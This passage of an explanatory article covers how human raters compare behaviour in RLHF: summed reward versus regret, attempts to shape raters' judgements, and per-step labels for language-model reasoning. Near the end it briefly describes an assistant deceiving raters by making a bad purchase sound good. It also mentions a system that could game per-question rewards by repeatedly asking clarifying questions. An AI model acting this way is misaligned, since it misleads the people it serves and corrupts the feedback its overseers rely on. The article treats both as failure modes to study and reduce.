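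The same simulation suggests that the algorithm could help when matching isn't possible. One simulated person knew that the grid had walls, and the other believed that a robot leaving one side would reappear on the other. They wanted the same thing but compared walks very differently, and the algorithm recovered the same reward from both. It would also have worked if they had judged by summed reward, which is the special case where V is zero. But the simulated people chose exactly as the algorithm assumed, whereas the delivery workers, who partly allowed for the starting state, would not have.

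### Can we change how people judge?

Researchers can try to get people to choose the way a preference model assumes, rather than improving the model to fit how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this: showing people the summed reward or regret of each stretch, training them to judge by one or the other, and changing only the wording of the question.

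Showing people the numbers worked well, but it requires already knowing the reward. Training people worked about as well in the same game, but when they had to apply the training to a new game, their answers no longer followed either model, possibly because the training had tired them out. Changing the question had a significant effect only for some models in some settings.

These results make it doubtful that people always compare behaviour in the same way. An observer who wants to learn present rewards can ask people to compare behaviour on that basis, but shouldn't assume that everyone will.

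### Comparisons of language-model outputs

When people compare two replies to the same prompt, each reply usually counts as a single action. Developers then train the model to produce high-scoring replies, one at a time. Knox and colleagues (2023) pointed out that this amounts to setting δ to 0, which is odd if the score is a reward, since later turns in the conversation also matter. Setting δ to 0 makes sense if the score is an advantage, because the best policy is then to choose the reply with the highest score.

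This kind of training counts the future only once, so a rater who prefers a reply because of where it will lead does little harm. Adding up the scores over a whole conversation would be riskier. If raters like clarifying questions because they lead to better answers, a system that receives a score for each question could keep asking them.

This problem arises more directly when training rewards the separate steps of a model's reasoning. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho et al., 2026) describes a common way to label a step automatically, by repeatedly completing the solution from that point and recording how often the answer is right. This label measures continuation value by construction, whatever we believe about human psychology, but algorithms often treat it as the step's reward.

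Kim and colleagues instead train models on regret and report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning benchmarks and datasets of human preferences. They also argue that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue, citing psychological research on how people imagine outcomes and alternatives. The gains show that the method is useful, but it could improve models without describing the raters correctly.

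Researchers also disagree about which future a rater imagines. The original regret model assumes the best possible future, while *SP3O* (2026) assumes that the rater predicts how the policy under evaluation would continue. This disagreement would not matter if both replies led to the same state, but two different replies never do, because each stays in the conversation. The observer would have to assume that the resulting states are equivalent. That may be reasonable for two finished, correct solutions that nobody will build on, and a preference between them would then reflect something like clarity.

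Advice can have consequences after the conversation ends. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes the value people expect when they rate an assistant from the value they would report after seeing what happened. The assistant can influence that expectation, for example by making a bad purchase sound good. The paper proposes simulating the consequences and showing them to raters before they judge. According to its theoretical analysis, this generally reduces the problem. In effect, it lengthens the stretch that raters judge, so their judgement depends less on a predicted final value. The simulation must be accurate, because its errors enter the learned reward in place of the rater's.
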